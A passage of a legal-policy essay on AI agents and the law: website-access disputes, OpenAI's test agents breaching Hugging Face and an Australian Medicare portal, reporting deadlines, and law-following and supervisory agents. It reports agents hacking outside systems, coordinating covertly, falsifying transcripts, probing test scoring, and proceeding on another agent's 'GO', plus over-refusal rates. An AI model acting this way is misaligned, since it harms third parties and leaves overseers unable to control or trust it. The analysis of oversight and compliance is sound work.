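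Courts also need someone to bring the right case. On 20 September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. The dispute differs enough from the one over Comet to need its own analysis, but Amazon and Meta do business together, as Constantin points out, and may prefer to settle privately. A second suit over Comet, filed on 27 November, alleges that the browser sent Perplexity the web addresses users visited after they had switched off a privacy setting (International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*). It is in the same district court, but is unlikely to clarify who accesses Amazon.

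Guidance issued in advance would reach more people sooner. Federal courts cannot issue it because they decide only actual disputes, but Congress could pass a law. The law could let account holders use software for anything they could do themselves, or it could let websites exclude agents if they say so clearly. Either rule would cover every site, but lawmakers would have to choose between them without the detailed facts that a case provides, and the rule might suit the agents of 2026 better than those of 2028.

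Prosecutors can move faster than Congress. In 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers not to bring charges under the federal act over good-faith security research. A similar policy on agents that act for an account holder would remove much of the fear of prosecution, but it would not stop private suits like Amazon's.

### What a gate can do in the meantime

A company can check some things while the law is unsettled. Its gate can require every request from an agent to carry a user-agent string that names the agent and the company. A web address is a simple field, so the gate can also compare it with a list of sites the company's lawyers have cleared, and hold any login to a site not on the list.

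Clearing a site is category approval. The entry for each site might record whose account the agent uses, what it may do there, whether the site's terms mention automated access, and when a lawyer read them. It should also record where the agent runs, because much depended on that in the Comet case. At 40 minutes a site, 30 sites would take 20 hours, about half of one lawyer's working week. The entry should lapse when the terms change, which software can detect by comparing the page with a saved copy.

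Honoring a refusal takes more care, because websites refuse in different ways. Some return an error code that any program can recognize. Amazon showed Muse's users a popup stating that access "by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". An agent might close such a popup as clutter, and a gate that checked only web addresses would not detect it. Software that reads the page could flag the message and add the site to a list of refusals. The refusals that mattered most in *Power Ventures* were letters, which reach a company by post or email, so a person has to add them to the list.

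A gate cannot settle a question that courts have left open. On 10 March, an engineer at a company that supplies shopping agents, following Chesney's ruling, would have coded a rule to stop the agent wherever a website had refused it. On 5 August, following the appeals court, she might have removed the rule. Both versions would have worked as written, but nobody could have calculated a miss rate or a false-block rate for either, because that requires knowing which actions the law forbids. The gate can hold the login and pass the question to a lawyer, who cannot look up the answer either but can decide how much risk the company should take.

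### Caution and who benefits from it

For most companies the cautious answer is sensible. The federal act is a criminal statute, and an agent refused by one supplier's website can often buy from another. The website's owner also bears costs that the agent's user doesn't see. Chesney found essentially undisputed evidence that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, including many hours of employees' time, on detecting and blocking Comet. Amazon also cited security risks, although the appeals court thought its evidence for them weak.

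Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's choice not to take part. Businesses can reasonably expect this of each other, however hacking laws are interpreted.

But if every legal department follows that advice, a website's refusal has the same effect as a law, whether or not any statute supports it. The appeals court could correct Chesney's reading only because Perplexity had ignored Amazon's objections and could pay for an appeal. Large websites have reasons to refuse that have little to do with security, such as protecting their advertising or their own agents. Judge Smith wrote that the injunction would "impair consumer choice" and needlessly limit a new technology.

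The case could also affect activities other than shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief for Perplexity with the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that work through volunteers' accounts, much as the Assistant works through its users' accounts. A platform that disliked their findings could refuse them access too.

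None of this requires an agent to hide. hiQ challenged LinkedIn's refusal by suing after it received the letter, and within about three months a judge had ordered LinkedIn to let it continue. Perplexity could have tried the same. It would have risked months without Amazon, a serious loss for a company selling a shopping agent, but the courts would have had one fewer factual dispute to resolve.

A sales department that uses an agent to collect a competitor's prices has no reason to start a test case, and its lawyer should tell it to comply if the website refuses the agent access. The lawyer could still keep a record of refusals that seem to have no good reason, which would be useful evidence if Congress or a regulator asked how websites treat agents.

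A company that wins in court may still be unable to use its agents on another company's website. Judge Smith noted that his decision leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. *hiQ* shows the risk, since a district court found in late 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon can also block an agent without going to court, as it did with Muse on a Sunday evening.

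## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and a Medicare portal

Amazon knew whose agent was shopping in its store, but in the summer of 2026, AI agents entered the computers of two organizations that learned only later that the agents were OpenAI's. In June, an agent retrieved non-public data from a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running internal tests both times, and nobody had told the agents to break in.

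### Hugging Face, May to August

The July agents were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products, and an experimental model that it did not plan to release drove most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
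| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports |

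Hugging Face had made the attack public but could not name OpenAI as the source. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a recorded OpenAI conference talk and found that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face after its own investigation.

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the outside report. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

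### The Medicare portal, June to November

The agent in the Medicare case was researching public spending on medicine. On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what followed. Most of these dates come from them, through Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
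| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | They brief the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
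| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee |

The email came 84 days after 18 June. OpenAI did not know about the access for up to 55 of those days, and knew for at least the remaining 29 without telling Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had read patient records or personal information. Australian officials rated the incident as low impact, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September stated that it had no regulatory implications. Within days, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up a taskforce.

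### Before the test, during it and afterward

A lawyer would have had the most time to review the tests before they began. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain the agents. But it had not switched on the protections its customers get, such as a second model that reviews risky actions. It also had not used its software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, though it had used that software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's summary of its findings mentions no legal review beforehand.

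A lawyer could not have predicted the attack, but she could have reviewed the test as one of a type of experiment in which agents practice hacking with most safeguards off. She would have asked whose computers the agents could reach if the sandbox failed, who was watching, and who had the authority to stop the run. Learning who was watching might have been enough for her to hold up the test. She would still have relied on engineers' claim that the sandbox was sound, much as Knight Capital's compliance staff relied on an incomplete list of systems.

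Nobody could have given legal advice on each step once the attack had started, because it began on a Saturday and involved hundreds of agents. The Medicare agent took about an hour, during the late morning in San Francisco, and OpenAI did not notice for weeks.

The decision to resume testing after the July outage was different because people made it, at human speed. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not realize that agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. If restarting had required a lawyer's approval, the lawyer would have begun by establishing the facts, as Upjohn's lawyers did with their questionnaire. She might have reached the team that had seen the signs, or she might have heard only from the people repairing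 the outage.

OpenAI has since changed who can make that decision. It promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. The monitors page researchers and security engineers automatically. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which is close to failing closed.

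OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is weaker than it sounds because the company improved the monitors using what it had learned from this attack, and the next attack may look different.

Afterward, OpenAI had to decide whom to tell, how soon and how much. A lawyer working at ordinary speed could have answered these legal questions in time, but OpenAI still got them wrong. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and so wrote to their technical counterparts. OpenAI now says it will notify an affected organization at once, even with partial information. It told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

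The agency had its own delays. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. and went unread for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox. On 18 September, eight days after the email arrived, the agency's security chief reported that he had just spoken to its chief lawyer about how to approach OpenAI.

### What starts each legal deadline

Several laws require organizations to report incidents within a fixed time. Under all of them, that time starts when someone learns of the incident, not when it happens.

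| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organization responsible for the personal data | Becoming aware of a breach | 72 hours to tell the authority |
| Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | The organization holding the personal information | Having reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach | 30 days to assess it, then notice as soon as practicable |
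| California's SB 53 | The developer of an advanced AI model | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Becoming aware of a serious incident | Generally 15 days |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The provider | Having relevant information about a serious incident | "Without undue delay" |

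If all three fixed periods at the top of the table had applied to OpenAI in the Medicare case, starting on 12 August, the GDPR's would have ended on 15 August and California's on 27 August. Australia's 30 days would have ended on 11 September, one day after OpenAI sent its email. None of these periods includes the weeks before OpenAI noticed the access, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. Slow detection can still breach other duties, such as the GDPR's requirement of adequate security.

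People can disagree about when an organization became aware of a breach. European data-protection authorities treat an organization as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. At OpenAI, one team saw in late May that agents were reaching the internet, but the company did not understand what had happened until July. At Services Australia, the warning sat in an inbox for a day and a half. An alert sent by a monitoring program to an unattended screen, much like Knight's unread emails, would raise the same question.

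### Which deadlines applied

On the published facts, OpenAI's 29-day wait in the Medicare incident did not clearly break any of these deadlines. Australia's scheme covers only breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm. It also requires the organization that holds the information to report, which would have been Services Australia, not OpenAI. These limits probably explain why officials saw no regulatory implications.

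The Hugging Face case is less clear. OpenAI says the agents obtained "limited private data" there. If that included personal data about people in Europe, and the breach posed a risk to them, Hugging Face had 72 hours from becoming aware of it to tell the authority. OpenAI caused the breach but was not responsible for Hugging Face's records. A lawyer could argue that it took on duties of its own for any personal data its agents copied.

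The AI Act's 15-day deadline did not apply because the duties on high-risk systems had not yet begun, but the Act's separate duty on the most powerful general-purpose models was already in force. A voluntary code of practice under the Act, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The dispute would be over whether the Act's duty covers a model that OpenAI used only internally. A regulator would have an easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a smaller part in the attack.

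California's law, SB 53, has produced the most public disagreement. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety practices and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025). The text published by Counsel Stack sets the reporting deadline at 15 days after discovery. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported.

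Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Lawmakers narrowed some of them to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

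That last category needs a closer look than Snow could have given it, because METR and Redwood reported on 26 August, 16 days after he testified, that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. The exception for tests may not apply, since the test measured hacking, not whether a model would deceive OpenAI. A "materially greater risk of catastrophe" is a standard, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether small-scale falsification meets it. If it does, the date of discovery would also matter, because a 15-day period counted from 20 July ended on 4 August.

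OpenAI has proposed broadening California's AI safety law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This duty would fix much of the problem with deadlines that start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, because the developer could no longer gain time by not looking. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would instead shorten the deadline to 72 hours, and three of its four triggers would require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

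Reporting more incidents would also give the state more to sort through. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early. They also urge the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The emergency services office's first annual report to the legislature on such incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

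### The official inquiries

American officials have mostly been asking what OpenAI knew and when. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general demanded transparency from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, one of the 15, followed with a subpoena on 20 August. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*, the subpoena cites only the state's law on deceptive trade practices and no law on data breaches or privacy. One of its 16 requests is for the names of all employees who have ever raised a safety concern about a model test. California's attorney general is also investigating.

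Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 9 September. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless". Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked that federal cybersecurity agencies get access to information about OpenAI's models. OpenAI told both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

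A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency, which enforces consumer-protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The industry-wide inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to press reports.

Australia's inquiry has gone furthest in public. At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologized and said that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had recently accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites, and it had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents. The taskforce was still considering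 whether the Medicare access was a crime. The government is weighing mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### What the logs can prove

A court or regulator would want to know what the agents did, which agent did it, and what the people running them knew. Logs are much stronger evidence on some of these points than on others.

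The best evidence of what agents did in a system is that system's own records. After OpenAI's email, Services Australia went through its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. The two accounts come from parties with different interests, and comparing them is manageable because only one agent was active, for about an hour.

An agent's own transcript is weaker evidence. METR and Redwood researchers found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had, in places, made it look as if it ran different commands from the ones it did. They described this as small-scale. Even so, a lawyer cannot treat a command's appearance in a transcript as proof that it ran. She needs a matching entry in a record the agent could not change, such as the log of a gate outside the agent or of the computer that received the command. The logs the AI Act requires would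 be of limited use here if the agent could edit them.

With hundreds of agents, it is also hard to tell which one was responsible for an action. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorization and went ahead. Either agent's transcript alone would mislead a reader, because the first does not show where the approval came from and the second does not show that the order was followed.

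This hardly matters for a claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI, because OpenAI ran all of the agents. It would matter a great deal if the agents had belonged to several companies, because each company could blame the others' agents for the decision. A court would then need the messages as well as the transcripts, with timestamps synchronized closely enough to show which came first.

When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system after the outage in early July, it also erased the agents' message board, apparently without realizing the board's significance. OpenAI has recovered part of the history, since its timeline begins with a message from 12 May. A lawyer present that week would have asked for a copy before the rebuild. A month later, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

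Laws that depend on intent or knowledge are concerned with people and companies, so what OpenAI's staff saw between late May and the restart in July is more important evidence than the agents' written reasoning, even though that reasoning looks like evidence of intent and one agent wrote during the attack that it was "arguably unauthorized". The outside researchers did not look into what staff saw. According to Mission Local, they had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI also defined the period under review, 7 to 13 July. Lawyers have long known how to collect staff emails, alerts and meeting notes, and Hawley and the states are now asking for them.

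The explanation of the agents' motive also changed as researchers read more. In late July, after Hugging Face published its technical account, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

People cannot read all of this material. At 30 seconds each, the 70,000 messages and files would take one person 583 hours to read, or more than 14 working weeks. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Reading at that rate for eight hours a day, they could have covered about a quarter of the messages and files. OpenAI is using its own models to search some 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day.

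That search is probably the only practical way to cover so much material, but it lets the company under scrutiny decide what its software looks for. METR wants outside investigators to have deep access, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators would need to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether training had encouraged the behavior. A regulator with a 15-day report would have only the company's first account of these matters.

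## Law-following AI: agents that judge legality themselves

During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build agents that would stop at that point. Such an agent would refuse to break important laws, even when its user ordered it to or when breaking them was the easiest way to finish a lawful task. The agent would then do the legal review itself, at its own speed.

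### Loyal agents and henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues start from a loyal agent, one that consistently follows its user's instructions and acts for the user's benefit. If loyalty is its only constraint, it will break the law whenever the benefit to the user outweighs the risk, and they call such an agent an AI henchman. A henchman may obey many laws for practical reasons, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal act even if nobody was likely to find out.

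O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a gang that tells an agent to extort money from members of an online chat who have made large gains on cryptocurrency. The agent identifies a 16-year-old, makes fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to his family and classmates. A law-following agent would refuse. The gang would then look for an AI henchman that would comply, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect the market to supply one unless the law discourages it.

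Most companies face a more ordinary version of the problem. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder gives ordinary instructions to three agents and does not supervise them. One collects data from websites, perhaps against their terms of service. Another looks for product ideas in patents, and the third writes glowing forecasts for investors that may amount to fraud. The founder asked for nothing illegal. Whether any agent broke the law depends on facts such as what the forecasts were based on.

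Legal scholars used to assume that engineers would have to translate each law into code before a computer could follow it, as C-Trace does with four duties under the GDPR. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this unnecessary. A model can read statutes and court decisions as they are, search for recent changes, and ask a lawyer about hard cases. It can also apply a standard, such as "undue delay", without anyone first turning it into a number.

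Proponents of law-following AI prefer law to ethics as a constraint because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. The duty is also familiar. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, explains that the law of agency already holds people accountable for illegal acts they commit on someone else's behalf.

The proposal targets governments first. Immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the fear of being sued does little to restrain a government that uses agents. In the second example, a president in 2032 orders military agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have a duty to disobey that order. O'Keefe and colleagues are less certain that private companies should have to use law-following agents.

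### Which laws, and how certain the agent must be

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They do not ask agents to obey every law perfectly, since helping with a murder is a much bigger problem than helping someone jaywalk. They leave the exact list of priority laws to later research.

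More than 40 scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge, England, in August 2025. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report a concern that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that legislators may never have meant some rules to apply so strictly. Software that checked the whole internet for GDPR breaches, for instance, could give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce. Having agents follow only a short list of serious prohibitions avoids most of this, but the list would probably leave out contract terms and filing rules, which are much of a legal department's work.

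The next choice is how much legal risk an agent may take. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it should refuse everything that might be illegal, partly because the law is often hard to predict and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. For example, Perplexity's refusal to keep Comet off Amazon led to an appeals court ruling.

A company might tell its agents to stop at a 1% chance of committing a serious crime but accept a 20% chance of breaking a minor filing rule. These thresholds are useful only if the agents' estimates are accurate, meaning that about one in five of the actions they rate at 20% are illegal. Nobody can check this accuracy on legal questions that courts never decide.

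O'Keefe and colleagues discuss three things an agent could do when the law is unclear, including relying on its own reading of the legal texts and predicting how a court would rule. An agent that relies on its own reading might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. Predicting a court's ruling ties the agent's decision to a human authority, but the prediction needs limits, because an agent could also raise its chances of winning by hiding evidence or bribing a judge. US federal courts already make a restricted prediction of this kind when they apply state law that the state's highest court has not settled. Prediction works badly for rules that seldom reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch.

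The agent could also ask a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this for some hard cases but warn that asking every time would make the agent much less efficient. The company's five lawyers would then face the same queue as before.

Many laws also depend on what someone knew or intended, and an agent may have no mental states. In their examples, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the same conduct by a person would support a finding of intent. Most workshop participants accepted a similar approach, which attributes to an AI system whatever intention best explains its behavior, though many remained skeptical of attributing mental states to AI at all.

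### How the law could require it

O'Keefe and colleagues identify four groups of people who could have a duty, and sketch what each duty might say:

| Who has the duty | Sample wording, simplified |
|---|---|
| Developers | Take reasonable care that the agent follows the law |
| Anyone in possession of an agent | Do not knowingly keep one that does not, with some exceptions |
| Deployers | Accept liability, even without fault, if the agent does not |
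| Users | Accept liability for knowingly using one that does not |

Legislators would then decide whether to enforce the duty before or after something goes wrong. Courts could award damages against a company whose agent broke the law and caused harm. But an agent's illegal conduct may be hard to detect, its victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss, and the company may be unable to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want some government AI agents to pass a test of how well they follow the law before anyone may use them. They are more cautious about requiring such a test of private companies and suggest lighter duties, such as publishing which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it does so.

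Other tools would make AI henchmen less useful. If a henchman tricked someone into a bad contract, the victim could cancel it. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that was not certified as law-following. Chip makers could design chips to run only certified agents, though that would give whoever issued the certificates great power.

The proposal would also make the agent a "legal actor", with legal duties but without the rights of a person or a company. At the workshop, some participants worried that this would draw attention away from developers. Others thought the idea did not go far enough, since fairly judging whether an agent had broken the law might require giving it rights such as legal counsel and an appeal.

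### Legal duties that wait for cheaper compliance

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) consider what happens to regulation if AI makes compliance cheap. They expect agents to track changes in the law, test other AI systems, watch for incidents, write reports and correspond with regulators. This work is expensive now, and they cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on tasks that regulation requires.

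O'Keefe and Frazier say they are on opposite sides of the general debate about regulating AI, but they agree on what they call an automatability trigger. Legislators would pass a law now that would take effect only once software could do most of the compliance work. This would protect small firms from a burden only large ones can bear, and legislators would not have to start from scratch when the technology was ready.

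Their sample law would penalize anyone who exported, without permission, a model that made it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every affected firm on fair terms, and wrongly clear or flag no more than 1% of models.

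The figures are only placeholders, but the 1% limit would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the test missed no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would need to see it identify about 300 of them without a mistake. There may not be 300 such models, and building them would itself be dangerous. Even a test that met the limit would produce many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. If 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, it would flag about 20, half of them harmless.

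An agent cannot guard a building or shorten a six-month waiting period set by law, so some work would stay slow or expensive. Paul Ohm, a law professor, is more optimistic. He argues in a Network Law Review essay that language models and agents can do most of the work the EU AI Act requires. Marino and Lane (2026) go further in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, arguing that AI systems can realistically comply at the necessary speed and scale only if algorithms do the work.

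In the Medicare incident, software that continuously searched OpenAI's logs might have found the access sooner, but it would have done less to shorten the 29 days that OpenAI then took to tell Australia.

### A second agent as supervisor

A company could also leave the business agent as it is and have another agent check its work. *Supervisory AI Agents for Legal Professional Rules of Conduct* (Ma and Hutcheson 2024) describes a planned prototype of this kind for lawyers who use AI, an "intelligent alarm" that would flag possible breaches of professional rules. The paper was written for CodeX, Stanford's legal informatics center.

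Norm Ai, an American compliance software company, now offers a commercial version. Its *Supervisory AI* describes a product that checks every output of a chatbot or agent against codified laws and company policies. The company says the product gives reasons with citations, keeps a separate audit trail, and can run in real time or afterward. Norm Ai's staff, whom it calls legal engineers, build and validate the codified rules, so people still do part of the legal interpretation in advance.

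Norm Ai (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had joined Stanford's CodeX as a corporate affiliate member. The research partnership covers compliance agents that supervise business agents under human oversight, according to *Norm Ai Partners With Stanford CodeX On Agentic AI Governance*, a trade press report. Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay, is also a fellow at CodeX, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *AI Agents and the Law*, so the partners are not entirely independent. A legal department should treat Norm Ai's product description as a vendor's claim and ask for miss rates and false-block rates on cases like its own.

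A supervisory agent could close the gap in speed because a company can run as many copies as it needs. The example company's 50 agents take 2,000 consequential actions an hour. If a model needs 30 seconds to read the record and judge each action, 17 copies can keep up. At five minutes per action, the same work would take 167 people. The company can also start more copies when many requests arrive at once, which it cannot do with lawyers. The agent under review can continue other parts of its task while it waits for a verdict.

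The supervisor can judge things that coded rules miss. It can consider whether the refund notice that contains a discount code has become marketing, or recognize that two purchase orders of €30,000 to the same supplier are really one order of €60,000. If the company lets it see the records of all 50 agents, it can also notice when one uses information that another should have kept secret.

### Accuracy on legal questions

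Poor early results made it look reckless to let AI agents judge legality themselves. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court fined a lawyer $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks published the same year, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models in that study recalled the correct rule only 59.2% of the time. These figures are now out of date.

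GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored almost 20 percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5, according to the workshop proceedings. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

Exams test only part of a supervisor's job, because they supply all the relevant facts, which a lawyer in a company has to find. LegalBench has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its questions in training, and the original study doesn't report how well lawyers do on the same tasks. The trial closest to a supervisor's work is the comparison with Rego and Cedar, in which Gemma 4 31B matched the human answers 97% of the time, though the cases were probably easy.

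When jurors apply the negligence standard to someone who skipped a precaution, they care more about how common the precaution is than about its cost and effectiveness. Most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. A study cited in the proceedings found that language models share the jurors' tendency. This should help an agent predict verdicts. But it may cause trouble later if agents do most of the work in some field, because which precautions are common there will then depend on what agents do.

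Researchers also debate whether models could act as judges. Kolt cites experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran that tested models on judicial decisions, and a reply of sorts, Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*.

An agent that knows the law may still break it. OpenAI's published rules for its models require them to comply with applicable laws. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, correctly refused between 85% and 99% of requests that broke OpenAI's content rules, depending on the test. It also refused between 15% and 29% of acceptable requests. Those tests covered what the model would write, and following rules while acting over many steps is harder. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that hesitated went ahead after another agent posted "GO". This shows that an agent can rightly question an action and then accept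 an answer that gives it no good reason to proceed. OpenAI was running the agent with reduced safeguards, so the attack is weak evidence of how often commercial agents would do the same.

Small error rates also add up at this volume. The example company's agents take 16,000 actions in an eight-hour day. Suppose 1% of them are illegal and the supervisor judges both legal and illegal actions correctly 95% of the time. It would miss eight of the 160 illegal actions, far fewer than would get through without review. It would also stop 792 legal ones, so more than four in five of its refusals would be wrong. If lawyers spent five minutes on each refusal, they would need almost 79 hours to review one day's refusals. The company could instead send most refusals back to the agent to try another way, as Claude Code's auto mode does, and have lawyers review only those the agent cannot resolve.

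### Shared mistakes and missing facts

If the business agent and its supervisor run on the same model, they may make the same mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly treats 100 illegal actions as legal. A supervisor that caught 95% of them, with errors independent of the agent's, would let five through. A supervisor with the same misunderstanding of the law could let through all 100, and its approval would make the company more confident. A company can reduce this risk by using a different developer's model, hiding the agent's explanations from the supervisor, and planting known violations to see which ones get through. Models from different developers may still have learned the same error from the same legal texts, so lawyers should write some of the planted cases.

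Missing facts are harder to fix. A supervisor would also approve the engineer's deletion of old test results before a lawsuit, unless the legal department had recorded the duty to preserve them somewhere the supervisor could read. Giving the supervisor more access helps, but then one system can read personnel files, deal documents and legal advice. People can also lie to the supervisor. The hackers who persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorized exercise would probably have told a supervisor the same story.

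A supervisor could also give conditional advice, as lawyers do, and approve an email "if the distributor has signed the confidentiality agreement". An ordinary gate could then look for the signed agreement and hold the email if it found none. The model would identify which facts matter, and the gate would check them against records.

### Predictions, borders and changes in the law

Like an agent's prediction of a ruling, a lawyer's advice is not the law, and it is often an estimate of what a court would do. But a lawyer usually explains how she reached her view, which lets a client or a judge find the weak step. The participants in Cambridge stressed that legal systems need explanations as well as predictions. If a supervisor reported only "82% likely to be lawful" and turned out to be wrong, the company would have nothing to argue.

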